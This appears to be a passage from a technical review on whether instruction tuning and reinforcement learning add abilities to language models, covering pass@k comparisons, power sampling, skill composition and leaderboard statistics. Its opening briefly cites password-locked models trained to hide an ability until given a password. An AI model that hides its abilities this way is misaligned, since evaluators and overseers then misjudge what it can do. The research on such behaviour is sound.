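Tuning could have changed what a model can do even though it changed so little, as two very short programs show. The first gives a password of 16 random letters to a model like those that Greenblatt and Roger trained to hide an ability, and the model starts solving problems it had been failing. The second tells a model which of a thousand artists had the most-streamed song of 2023, a fact from after its pretraining. The password takes about 75 bits and the artist about 10, but only the second program adds something the model never had.

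Small changes can also have large effects on tasks with many steps. If a model has to get ten steps right to solve a problem, it solves about 35% of such problems at 90% accuracy per step and about 90% at 99% accuracy. Changing a few weights could therefore turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, if the change makes a common operation reliable, such as carrying a digit in addition. We can't decide from the weights alone whether to call this a new ability or better use of an old one.

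A small change can show where most of the information came from. If a program is far too short to contain a method for solving the problems, the method must have come mostly from the model. This applies to both the short programs for GSM8K and the random changes. It doesn't show that the original model could have done the task in practice, because the missing bits may be very hard to find. A prompt with two solved examples is easy to write, but finding the right 3.7 million weights to delete took reinforcement learning with thousands of marked problems.

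Lu and colleagues allowed 128 attempts at each problem to check whether their deletions had only made the models more consistent. Llama 3 8B Instruct solved 95.3% of GSM8K at least once before training and 99.6% afterwards. For the Qwen2.5 7B base model, the figure on the six mathematics tests rose from 74.0% to 80.1%. Deleting a tiny share of the weights let both models solve problems that they had previously failed in all 128 attempts.

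## Whether a base model given many attempts matches its tuned version

Lu and colleagues count the problems that a model solves at least once in 128 attempts, which is a common way to test whether training has added an ability or only made an existing one more reliable. A model chooses its tokens partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. If the base model sometimes writes a correct solution, it already had the ability before tuning. If it keeps failing where the tuned model succeeds, tuning has probably added the ability.

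Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model's pass@k on a benchmark is its probability of solving a problem at least once in k attempts, averaged over all the problems. For example, a base model might solve each problem with probability 0.05 per attempt, while its tuned version solves half of them with probability 0.6 per attempt and never solves the rest.

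| Attempts | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 4 | 19% | 49% |
| 16 | 56% | 50% |
| 64 | 96% | 50% |

The base model overtakes the tuned one at 14 attempts. Tuning made half the problems much easier for the model, but it can no longer solve the other half. The score on a single attempt reflects only the improvement.

In a real experiment nobody knows p. Researchers generate n answers to each problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and estimate

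pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. With four answers, one of them correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

### Comparisons of instruction tuning alone

Most experiments that compare base and tuned models over many attempts study reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a later stage of training than instruction tuning. There is much less evidence on instruction tuning itself. Munjal and colleagues compared base and instruct models given 20 attempts, but their sampling methods gave the base models much more varied answers.

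*A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) compares Meta's Code Llama models with their instruct versions on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Each answer must pass several automated tests, so a model can hardly succeed by guessing.

| Code Llama | Base, 1 attempt | Instruct, 1 attempt | Base, 100 attempts | Instruct, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 33.5 | 34.8 | 85.9 | 88.1 |
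| 13B | 36.0 | 42.7 | 89.8 | 91.6 |
| 34B | 48.8 | 41.5 | 93.0 | 93.5 |

With 100 attempts, the instruct version leads at every size, but by fewer than four problems. Tuning lowered the 34-billion-weight model's score by 7 points with one attempt but did not lower it with 100. Tuning seems to have changed how often these models succeed far more than which problems they can solve, although the scores with 100 attempts are too close to 100% to show much difference.

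*Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Fine-tuning raised its score on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 from 72.9% to 77.3% on one attempt. With many attempts, both versions solved 28 problems (93.3%). The original was already a reasoning model, so this result shows the effect of further tuning, not of tuning a base model.

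Longer fine-tuning can also reduce the number of problems a model solves when given many attempts. Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, trained the base version of Llama-3 8B on 12,000 MATH problems. After one pass through the data, it solved 4.4% of the test problems on the first attempt and 82.5% within about 4,000 attempts. After four passes, the figures were 7.4% and 63.0%. The researchers found that the model had become overconfident, putting more and more probability on its most likely answer. That answer was often wrong, so further attempts mostly repeated it.

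They compared stages of tuning with one another, not with the untuned model. They also trained the model to give its answer without any working. Many MATH answers are small whole numbers, so a good part of that 82.5% probably came from lucky guesses, and the later fall may mean only that the model's guesses became less varied.

Ordinary instruction tuning has a similar effect on confidence. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) finds that it made every model tested more confident without a matching gain in accuracy, and made each model's explanations more alike. An instruct model may therefore gain less from extra attempts even if it has lost no ability. Tuning can also increase variety, and *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method designed to do so. The six models whose programs were least varied before this tuning gained 2.8 to 21.5 points when allowed 100 or more attempts.

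The best evidence that supervised tuning can add abilities comes from distillation, in which a model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger one. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its distilled version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The distilled model stayed well ahead no matter how many attempts both were given. In a quite different test, Wang and Heckel found that a DeepSeek-R1-Distill model also kept its lead after equal training. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning increased the number of distinct correct solutions a model produced, whereas reinforcement learning reduced it.

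### Base models that overtake after reinforcement learning

Yue and colleagues mainly study reinforcement learning in which a program marks the answers. For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion weights with versions that other teams had trained directly from them, without instruction tuning. For programming and questions about images, the starting models had already had some tuning. They gave the starting models and the trained versions the same prompts, with no solved examples.

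The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, with up to 1,024 attempts, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

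In a more controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH. They tested it on 821 other problems from the same set and on MATH-500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
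| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 training steps, the base and trained models solve almost the same share of problems at 256 attempts, with the trained model slightly ahead on MATH-500. On Omni-MATH, models trained with three of the six algorithms tested also scored slightly higher than the base model. The trained model falls clearly behind only with longer training. These figures better support the claim that reinforcement learning makes few new problems solvable than the claim that it always makes the model unable to solve some that it could solve before.

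Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the base model can already produce every line of reasoning that the trained model produces. They base this partly on the high probability the base model gives to the trained model's answers. But they measured this probability on only two AIME problems, with 16 answers to each, which is very little support for such a general claim.

### Lucky guesses and unfinished answers

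A model given many attempts can reach the right answer by accident. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random 1,024 times per problem would hit the right number on about 64% of problems, or 19 of 30. Models don't guess evenly, but one correct number among a thousand attempts is still weak evidence that the model can solve the problem.

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that Pythia-160M, a tiny base model, solved 0.27% of MATH problems on one attempt and 57% within 10,000. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems that are nearly impossible to solve by guessing, every Pythia model scored zero even with 10,000 attempts.

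Yue and colleagues therefore read by hand the solutions to the hardest problems, those that a model got right less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, excluding one ambiguous case. Guessing seems to help both models about equally, although six problems is a small sample. The similar results in programming are more reassuring.

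Other flaws in the comparison can lower the base model's score. It may reach the length limit before finishing or fail to state its answer in the required form. In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026), a base model with 1.7 billion weights scored 51.2% with 256 attempts, while its trained version scored 48.3%. For the model with 4 billion weights, the trained version scored one point higher, but 21.6% of the base model's answers exceeded the length limit, compared with 1.2% after training. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) finds that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved more on problems where its base version had often failed to give a final answer.

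### Problems that become solvable during training

A model's score at high k could fall even as it learns to solve some new problems, if it stops being able to solve others. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues argue that this happens. In a typical setup, the model makes eight attempts at each training problem. If one succeeds, the chance of solving the problem in a single attempt is perhaps 1/8, so the chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is already almost 1. More training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it keeps concentrating probability on a few solutions.

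Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 passes. Between the fifth pass and the last, its average score on two other benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt per problem and fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved.

Chance can produce some of that movement. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has about a 28% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and would then probably solve it in the next 256 attempts without any training. In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. That result is hard to explain if reinforcement learning can never extend the range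 of problems a model can solve.

Standard reinforcement learning does little for problems the model rarely solves, because when every attempt fails there is no correct solution to reinforce (*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2026). If given eight attempts, a model that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail all of them 85% of the time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes much of the loss in solvable problems to these borderline cases, where training can commit the model to a common wrong approach before it samples the rare correct one.

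Another proposed remedy is longer training, which Mingjie Liu and colleagues argue in *ProRL* (2025) expands the range of problems a model can solve with reinforcement learning. Length alone can't be enough, since the longer runs by Yue and colleagues and by Chen, Zheng and colleagues did worse at 256 attempts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K when reinforcement learning starts from unfinished base models, but base models often need more than 32 attempts to catch up.

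In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 base models directly with reinforcement learning, after removing any training problems that duplicated the tests. They then sampled 512 answers to each of the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

| Attempts | 4B base | 4B trained | 8B base | 8B trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 28.3 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 38.6 | 50.1 |
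| 128 | 52.5 | 57.1 | 58.1 | 60.6 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 68.3 | 66.8 |

The base models needed about 256 attempts to catch up, and their leads at that point are too small to mean much. So on hard problems the trained model keeps its advantage over many attempts, even if it ends up solving no problems that the base model can't.

Zhang and colleagues also had the 4-billion-parameter base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain in single-attempt score. Starting the answers with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% alone. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate the trained model's self-checks, cut the score from 10.0% to 4.5%. The trained model had evidently learned where a check was useful as well as which words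 to use.

With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems, 6 points more than the trained model. The mixture's lead over the base model was about as large but not statistically significant. The trained model's pass@256 may therefore understate how useful the model's choices are, because its answers have become too alike. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that those choices lead to solutions the base model could never find.

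### Learning to combine skills

Artificial tasks allow a cleaner test, because the researchers know exactly what the model has learned beforehand. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model functions that change strings of letters. One function might reverse a string and another repeat its last letter. Applying both in that order turns "abc" into "cba" and then "cbaa".

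In an accompanying blog post, Yuan and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning on single functions made the model better at those functions but did not teach it to combine them. Reinforcement learning on simple combinations taught the model to combine functions, including in new pairs and in longer chains than any in its training. Next-token training on the same data had no such effect. The skill carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. The researchers think studies such as Yue and colleagues' find no new skills because they use problems that the base model already solves fairly often.

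Others have reproduced part of this. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that Llama-3.2-1B scored 36.9% on unfamiliar combinations after learning the separate skills and then practising combinations with reinforcement learning. It scored 10.5% with supervised training on the combined problems. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each skill but mostly failed when a problem needed both. This agrees with Yuan and colleagues' result for single functions.

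*Select and Improve* (2026) contradicts them on a more important point. It used reinforcement learning to train models on problems with three to five linked parts. The models improved a great deal if their earlier supervised tuning had included two-part problems, but not at all if it hadn't, even though they knew every separate skill. In this case, supervised tuning started the habit of combining skills, and reinforcement learning extended it.

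*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (ICML 2026) reports one of the strongest results suggesting that tuning can add new abilities. The researchers pretrained a small network on rules for rewriting symbols, so they knew everything in its training data and could check each step it wrote. After reinforcement learning, the network solved new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with many more attempts. It had learned to merge several rewriting steps into one and reused the merged steps across problems. But this learning depended on how pretraining had organised the simple steps, and results from such a small network may not apply to large language models.

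*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes a position between the two sides, arguing that training makes single steps more reliable and that these gains multiply over a long problem. On a 30-step problem, raising accuracy per step from 80% to 95% raises the success rate from about one in 800 attempts to more than one in five. In a test with 256 attempts, the base model would probably fail every time, so the improvement would look like a new ability.

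### Sampling better answers from a base model

If reinforcement learning mainly makes a base model's best answers more likely, choosing answers from the base model more cleverly should have much the same effect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with a method called power sampling. It replaces the probability p of each complete answer with one proportional to

p^α

They used α = 4, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

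Lowering the temperature sharpens the choice of each token separately, whereas power sampling also takes into account the complete answers each token can lead to. Suppose an answer can begin with A, which has one continuation with a total probability of 0.4, or with B, which has three continuations with a total probability of 0.2 each. With α = 2, sampling at the equivalent temperature gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 0.6² = 0.36, so B is more likely. Power sampling gives A the same weight but B only 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so A, which begins the most probable complete answer, is more likely.

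Nobody can list every possible answer and rescale the probabilities, so Karan and Du approximate. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The method then picks a random point in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and accepts the new version with probability

min(1, [p(new)^α × q(old)] / [p(old)^α × q(new)])

q is the probability that the rewriting step would produce that version from the other. After ten rewrites, the model moves on to the next block. The method uses no correct answers or training, but the model must generate about nine times as many tokens.

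| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning in mathematics and beat it in programming, which the reinforcement learning had not covered. With many attempts on MATH-500, it also solved more problems than the trained model and as many as ordinary sampling from the base model. However, low temperature alone provided most of the gain. It accounted for 19 of the 25 points Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained on MATH-500, so the "base" column makes the untrained model look much weaker than it is.

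Zhang and colleagues repeated the test of power sampling against ordinary sampling at temperature 0.6 and found a smaller benefit. On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning in three models. On the harder AIME problems, it brought no consistent gain. For the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model, the share of answers that never reached a conclusion rose from 12% to 22%. Reinforcement learning therefore does more than sharpen the base model's existing preferences, at least on hard problems and with this sampler.

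*Power-SMC* (2026) describes a later version of the method that is 7 to 40 times faster, with similar accuracy. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the rewriting on places where the model's prediction of the next token is uncertain. A better sampler could still close more of the gap on AIME, although Zhang and colleagues tried their own selective version there without success.

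### One success in a thousand attempts

No number of failures proves that a model can't solve a problem. After 256 failures in a row, a success rate of 1% is still plausible. Allowing unlimited attempts would make the test meaningless, because a program that typed random characters would eventually write every correct solution. A claim that the base model can solve a problem therefore needs to specify the number of attempts.

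The value of a rare success depends on whether anyone can recognise it. A programmer with a good set of tests can run a model a thousand times and keep the one program that passes. Identifying that attempt among the thousand takes only about 10 bits of information. Someone asking for medical advice has no such test, and an agent that deletes the wrong files can't go back and try again.

Without an answer key, a user can take the most common of several answers. Zhang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter base model got 16.7% of AIME problems right, averaged over the four years, when its most common answer out of 16 was used, compared with 19.3% for the trained model with a single answer.

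## How to group model variants when many are compared

Repeated sampling compares one base model with one tuned version, but a base model on a public leaderboard can have hundreds of tuned versions. Zhang, Jin and colleagues counted more than 600 tuned versions of Llama 3 8B on the second Open LLM Leaderboard (*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, 2026). An analyst studying tuning across so many models has to choose which ones to compare with each other, and that choice can reverse the result.

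### How a base model can create a false link

Suppose developers make two tuned versions each of base models A and B.

| Model | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| A, version 1 | 40 | 20 |
| A, version 2 | 60 | 20 |
| B, version 1 | 60 | 50 |
| B, version 2 | 80 | 50 |

The usual way to fit a straight line to such data gives it the slope

slope = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

where x is the score on instruction following, y is the score on mathematics, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages, here 60 and 35. The slope is 600/800, so mathematics rises by 0.75 points for each point of instruction following. That looks like evidence that teaching a model to follow instructions also makes it better at mathematics.

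But version 2 of each model follows instructions 20 points better than version 1 and is no better at mathematics. The slope comes entirely from B being better than A at both. This is confounding, because the base model affects both scores and so creates a correlation between them that tuning did not cause.

The remedy is to give each base model its own constant:

mathematics = a(base) + b × instruction following

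When A and B have separate constants, b is zero. Each constant applies to all versions of one base model, unlike the family intercepts in Sloth.

Confounding can also hide a real link. Suppose A's versions scored 60 and 80 on instruction following and 20 and 30 on mathematics, while B's scored 40 and 60 on instruction following and 30 and 40 on mathematics. Within each base model, the mathematics score would rise by half a point for each point of instruction following, but a line fitted to all four models would be flat.

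### Five designs for the same models

Adding the two base models to the first example lets us compare the designs. Model A scores 20 on both tests. Model B, which had ten times as much pretraining compute, scores 40 on instruction following and 50 on mathematics.

| Design | Question | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base models only | How do scores grow with pretraining? | Ten times the compute goes with 20 more points on instruction following and 30 more on mathematics |
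| Separate families | What will another size of this same model score? | Six families, each with its own level |
| Variants nested under their base model | Among models with the same pretraining, which scores rise together? | Mathematics does not rise with instruction following |
| Matched base-instruct differences | How much do scores change from a base model to its instruct version? | With version 1 as the instruct version, 20 points on instruction following and none on mathematics |
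| Best tuned score at each level of compute | How high a score can a developer hope for with a given pretraining budget? | 60 and 20 at the lower level, 80 and 50 at the higher |

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's main analysis uses only base models, so it can't measure tuning at all. Sloth and Cai and colleagues use separate families, which suits forecasting but throws away the information that A's two versions have the same parent. A nested design keeps it by splitting each version's level into two parts:

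level of a version = level of its base model + effect of its tuning

An analyst can then estimate the average tuning effect across all base models and how much the effect varies among them. This also helps with families that contain only one base model, because a version with no counterparts of other sizes still shares a base level with the other versions of that model.

### Treating the base model as a common cause

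Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, used a nested design on the second Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard lists a base for each model, but that base is often itself a tuned version. The researchers therefore used name, architecture and size to trace 3,360 of the 4,576 models to their original base.

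They then checked whether the same few skills explain the scores of every family in the same way, as Sloth also assumes. For each of the eight most common base models, they ran a principal component analysis on its tuned versions and compared the three main components. The components were nearly the same for Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B. They were clearly different for Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 0.5B, so the assumption fails for some base models.

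How models are grouped also affects predictions of their scores. In one test, the researchers hid the scores on three benchmarks for about half of the models tuned from Qwen2.5 14B, then estimated the hidden scores statistically. For 19 of the 20 possible choices of three benchmarks, the error was smaller when the estimates used only Qwen2.5 14B and models tuned from it than when they used the whole leaderboard.

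For the base models with similar components, Jin and colleagues tried to work out which skills affect which others. They assumed the following:

1. Each benchmark score is a weighted sum of a few skills, and the weights are the same for every base model.
2. The skills have an order. Each can depend on the skills before it but not on those after it. The strength of these links can differ between base models.
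3. Each skill also varies for reasons of its own, such as a developer's decision to train on instruction data. These sources of variation are independent of one another and don't follow a bell curve.

With three skills, the equations within one base model are

skill₁ = s₁

skill₂ = w₂₁ skill₁ + s₂

skill₃ = w₃₁ skill₁ + w₃₂ skill₂ + s₃

where each s is a skill's own source of variation and each w is the strength of a link. In this scheme, tuning is a change to one or more of the sources.

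The third assumption addresses Sloth's rotation problem. If two independent variables follow identical bell curves, rotating them gives another independent pair, and no amount of data can show which pair is the original. With other distributions, rotation generally makes the variables depend on each other, so we can find the original pair.

In the best fit, general reasoning, which shows mainly in BBH and MMLU-Pro, affects instruction following, which in turn affects mathematics. The second link had a weight of about 0.3 for the two Llama models and between 0.5 and 0.6 for the two Qwen2.5 models.

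The researchers left out Qwen2 7B because the equations fitted better without it, so the good fit to the other four is partly a result of that choice. The name "instruction following" can also mislead, because the formula for that skill gives a weight of 0.77 to the MATH score as well as 0.93 to the IFEval score.

### A link between skills or a feature of the test

Jin and colleagues prove that, even under these assumptions, the method identifies each skill only up to added multiples of the skills before it in the chain. They chose the multiples that made each skill match one benchmark as closely as possible.

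This choice bears directly on whether tuning changes ability. Leave out general reasoning, and take 0.3 as the weight of instruction following. Here are two descriptions of the same scores:

| | Description 1 | Description 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the MATH score depends on | skill₃ | skill₃ + 0.3 × skill₂ |
| What mathematical skill depends on | 0.3 × skill₂ + s₃ | s₃ |
| MATH score | 0.3 × skill₂ + s₃ | 0.3 × skill₂ + s₃ |

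The leaderboard data is consistent with both descriptions. In description 1, better instruction following makes a model better at mathematics. In description 2, it raises the test score without improving mathematical skill, perhaps because more answers are in the required form.

Description 2 can remove the link for the Llama models but would still leave nearly half of it for the Qwen2.5 models, because the benchmark weights have to be the same for every base model. The remainder could be a real effect on mathematical skill. It could also mean that the form of the answer matters more for Qwen2.5 models on this test, although the first assumption rules that out.

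### Tuning on about 500 instruction-following examples

Jin and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they tuned four base models on the prompts from IFEval, with answers written by GPT-4. Their 2025 blog post of the same title gives the number of examples as roughly 500. The table shows scores before and after tuning.

| Base model | IFEval | MATH (hardest problems) | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
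| Llama 3 8B | 12 → 50 | 5 → 5 | 33 → 33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33 → 50 | 23 → 28 | 44 → 44 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 36 → 55 | 29 → 32 | 53 → 52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16 → 63 | 13 → 12 | 41 → 40 |

The rise on IFEval means little, because the models had trained on the test's own prompts. The mathematics scores rose by 5 and 3 points for the Qwen2.5 models and hardly moved for the other two. The paper's figures show no gain for Llama 3 8B, although the blog post describes one. The researchers don't give the uncertainty of these scores, so a change of 3 points may be partly noise.

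About 500 examples of keeping to a word limit or using a keyword are very unlikely to have taught Qwen2.5 competition mathematics. Jin and colleagues suggest that some of the improvement in mathematics after post-training comes from better instruction following rather than better mathematical reasoning. That fits description 2 and the way the leaderboard marked MATH, since its program rejected correct answers in the wrong form. It might also explain the result for Llama 3 8B, because a model that solves very few problems has few correct answers to lose to bad formatting. Counting the answers the program couldn't read before and after tuning would test this.

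The researchers also tuned models on BBH, but the models' BBH scores barely improved. They suspect that general reasoning depends mostly on pretraining and is hard to improve by tuning alone.

### What happened when two base models joined the analysis

When Jin and colleagues repeated the analysis with Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B included, the first skill changed from general reasoning to a trade-off, in which a model does better on BBH and MMLU-Pro and worse on IFEval and MATH, or the reverse. Both patterns were already in the data, and the researchers found it hard to argue that either made more sense as the start of the chain. The link from general reasoning to instruction following is therefore unreliable.

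The other two skills kept their meaning, and Jin and colleagues call the link between them stable. The link stayed positive for all six base models, but its weight fell from 0.27 to 0.12 for Llama 3 8B and from 0.31 to 0.14 for Llama 3.1 8B, although the scores of those models' versions were the same as before. The two new base models had fewer than 100 tuned versions each, which may have made the estimates less reliable.

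### Matched differences for four base models

The simplest way to study tuning is to subtract each base model's score from its instruct version's score. This cancels out anything the two share, including size and pretraining data. Jin and colleagues list the average scores of the instruct versions of their four base models, excluding versions specialised in mathematics. The table shows the differences in percentage points.

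| Base model | IFEval | MATH | BBH | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +41 | +6 | +5 | +2 | −3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +28 | +10 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +46 | +26 | +3 | −4 | −8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +41 | +4 | +6 | 0 | −2 |
| Average | +39.0 | +11.5 | +3.0 | −0.8 | −3.8 |

Scores rose in all four pairs, by a lot for instruction following and by 4 to 26 points for mathematics. If we treat these four base models as a sample of base models in general, the 95% confidence interval for the average gain is about 27 to 51 points on IFEval and −4 to 27 on MATH. Four pairs are too few to say how much tuning usually helps with mathematics.

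In a separate analysis, Jin and colleagues compared tuned and untuned models that had similar amounts of pretraining compute but not necessarily the same base. The gains were much smaller, at 14 points on IFEval and 4 on MATH. Part of the gap comes from the choice of models, since this analysis covers tuned models in general, and some score below their own base. The researchers also warn that the comparison could be biased. If developers who want a good mathematics model tend to start from Qwen, it mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of choosing Qwen.

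Matching on the base model avoids this problem, but the score difference within each pair still reflects all of post-training, not only instruction tuning, and each pair still needs a fair test. The analyst should also fix a rule for choosing the instruct version before seeing any scores, such as taking the developer's first official release, because picking the best of several hundred versions would measure something else.

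### The best scores at each level of compute

*Prescriptive Scaling* picks out the best versions to estimate what score a developer can hope to reach after post-training, given the compute used for pretraining. Zhang and colleagues, the same four researchers who wrote the study of the three-skill chain, used about 5,000 existing sets of scores and tested about 2,400 more models themselves.

For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the 98th percentile of the tuned models' scores:

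boundary = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + b log₁₀ C))

C is the compute used to pretrain the base model, and the other letters are constants to estimate, with b at least zero so the curve never falls. The fitting method adds a penalty of 0.98 for each point a model scores above the curve and 0.02 for each point it scores below. With 100 models at one level of compute, these penalties balance when two models are above the curve and 98 are below.

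Using the highest score instead would have caused two problems. First, the highest score tends to rise with the number of models. If scores at some level of compute follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the best of 20 models will score about 69 on average and the best of 600 about 81, while the 98th percentile is about 71 in both cases. Second, a single odd model can determine the highest score. A version of Llama 3.2 1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH, while the next best scores for that base model were 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but they note that an isolated jump can come from training on the test questions.

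The table gives the boundary at 10²⁴ operations, roughly what it takes to train a model with 14 billion weights on 12 trillion tokens.

| Benchmark | Boundary at 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.8% |
| BBH | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 56.3% |
| MATH (hardest problems) | 53.9% |
| MuSR | 53.5% |
| GPQA | 42.4% |

Zhang and colleagues then compared the boundary with the scores of official base models. Base models were already close to it on MMLU-Pro but well below it on MATH and IFEval. This matches the four pairs above, which showed large changes in instruction following, sizeable changes in mathematics and little change on a test that depends heavily on knowledge.

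The boundary also moved faster on some benchmarks than on others. A boundary fitted to one period still fit the next period well on BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, but newer models kept exceeding it on MATH. In a related analysis by model size, the 98th-percentile score for models with 13 billion weights rose from 3% to 94% on MATH between the earliest and latest models in the data, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro.

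### Why the boundary does not isolate tuning

Tuning is only one of several things that contribute to the distance from a base model to the boundary. Models with the same pretraining compute can have very different pretraining data, so the top scores may belong to versions of a better base model. Newer base models have often trained on more mathematics and on instruction data, so the rise in MATH scores over time may also come partly from better base models. The training recipes behind the top scores also differ, and can include reinforcement learning, training on a stronger model's answers, or training on questions much like those in the test.

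Selecting high-scoring variants also increases their distance from the base model. If tuning had no effect on average, and 600 versions of a base model varied around its score with a standard deviation of 5 points, the 98th percentile would still be about 10 points above the base model.

Zhang and colleagues partly deal with the first problem by also comparing each base model with the best of its own tuned versions. The gains were again largest on IFEval and MATH. But this comparison uses the highest score, so a base model with 600 tuned versions has far more chances to show a large gain than one with ten.

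Selection tends to make the distance larger, so a small distance is more informative than a large one. Developers have tuned popular base models in hundreds of ways, yet the best results on MMLU-Pro are still not far above the base models' own. That is fairly strong evidence that the tuning methods of the time added little to what MMLU-Pro measures. The large distances on MATH and IFEval show that some recipe applied to some base model reached a high score, but not which part of the recipe was responsible.

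### Counting relatives as separate evidence

Adding more versions of A and B to the invented example would make the pooled slope of 0.75 look ever more certain, though the data would still contain only two base models. A standard formula shows how much such repetition is worth. If n models have scores that correlate equally with one another at ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

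independent models. Twenty versions of one base model with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.9 models. A study of 100 models, made up of 20 versions of each of five base models, would have the evidence of fewer than ten.

The right value for ρ is not obvious. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) reports how similarly five tuned versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B performed on MMLU and GSM8K. When all the questions were pooled, the typical correlation between two versions' correct answers was 0.90. But leaderboards usually rank models by their average benchmark score, and for that average the correlation was only 0.46.

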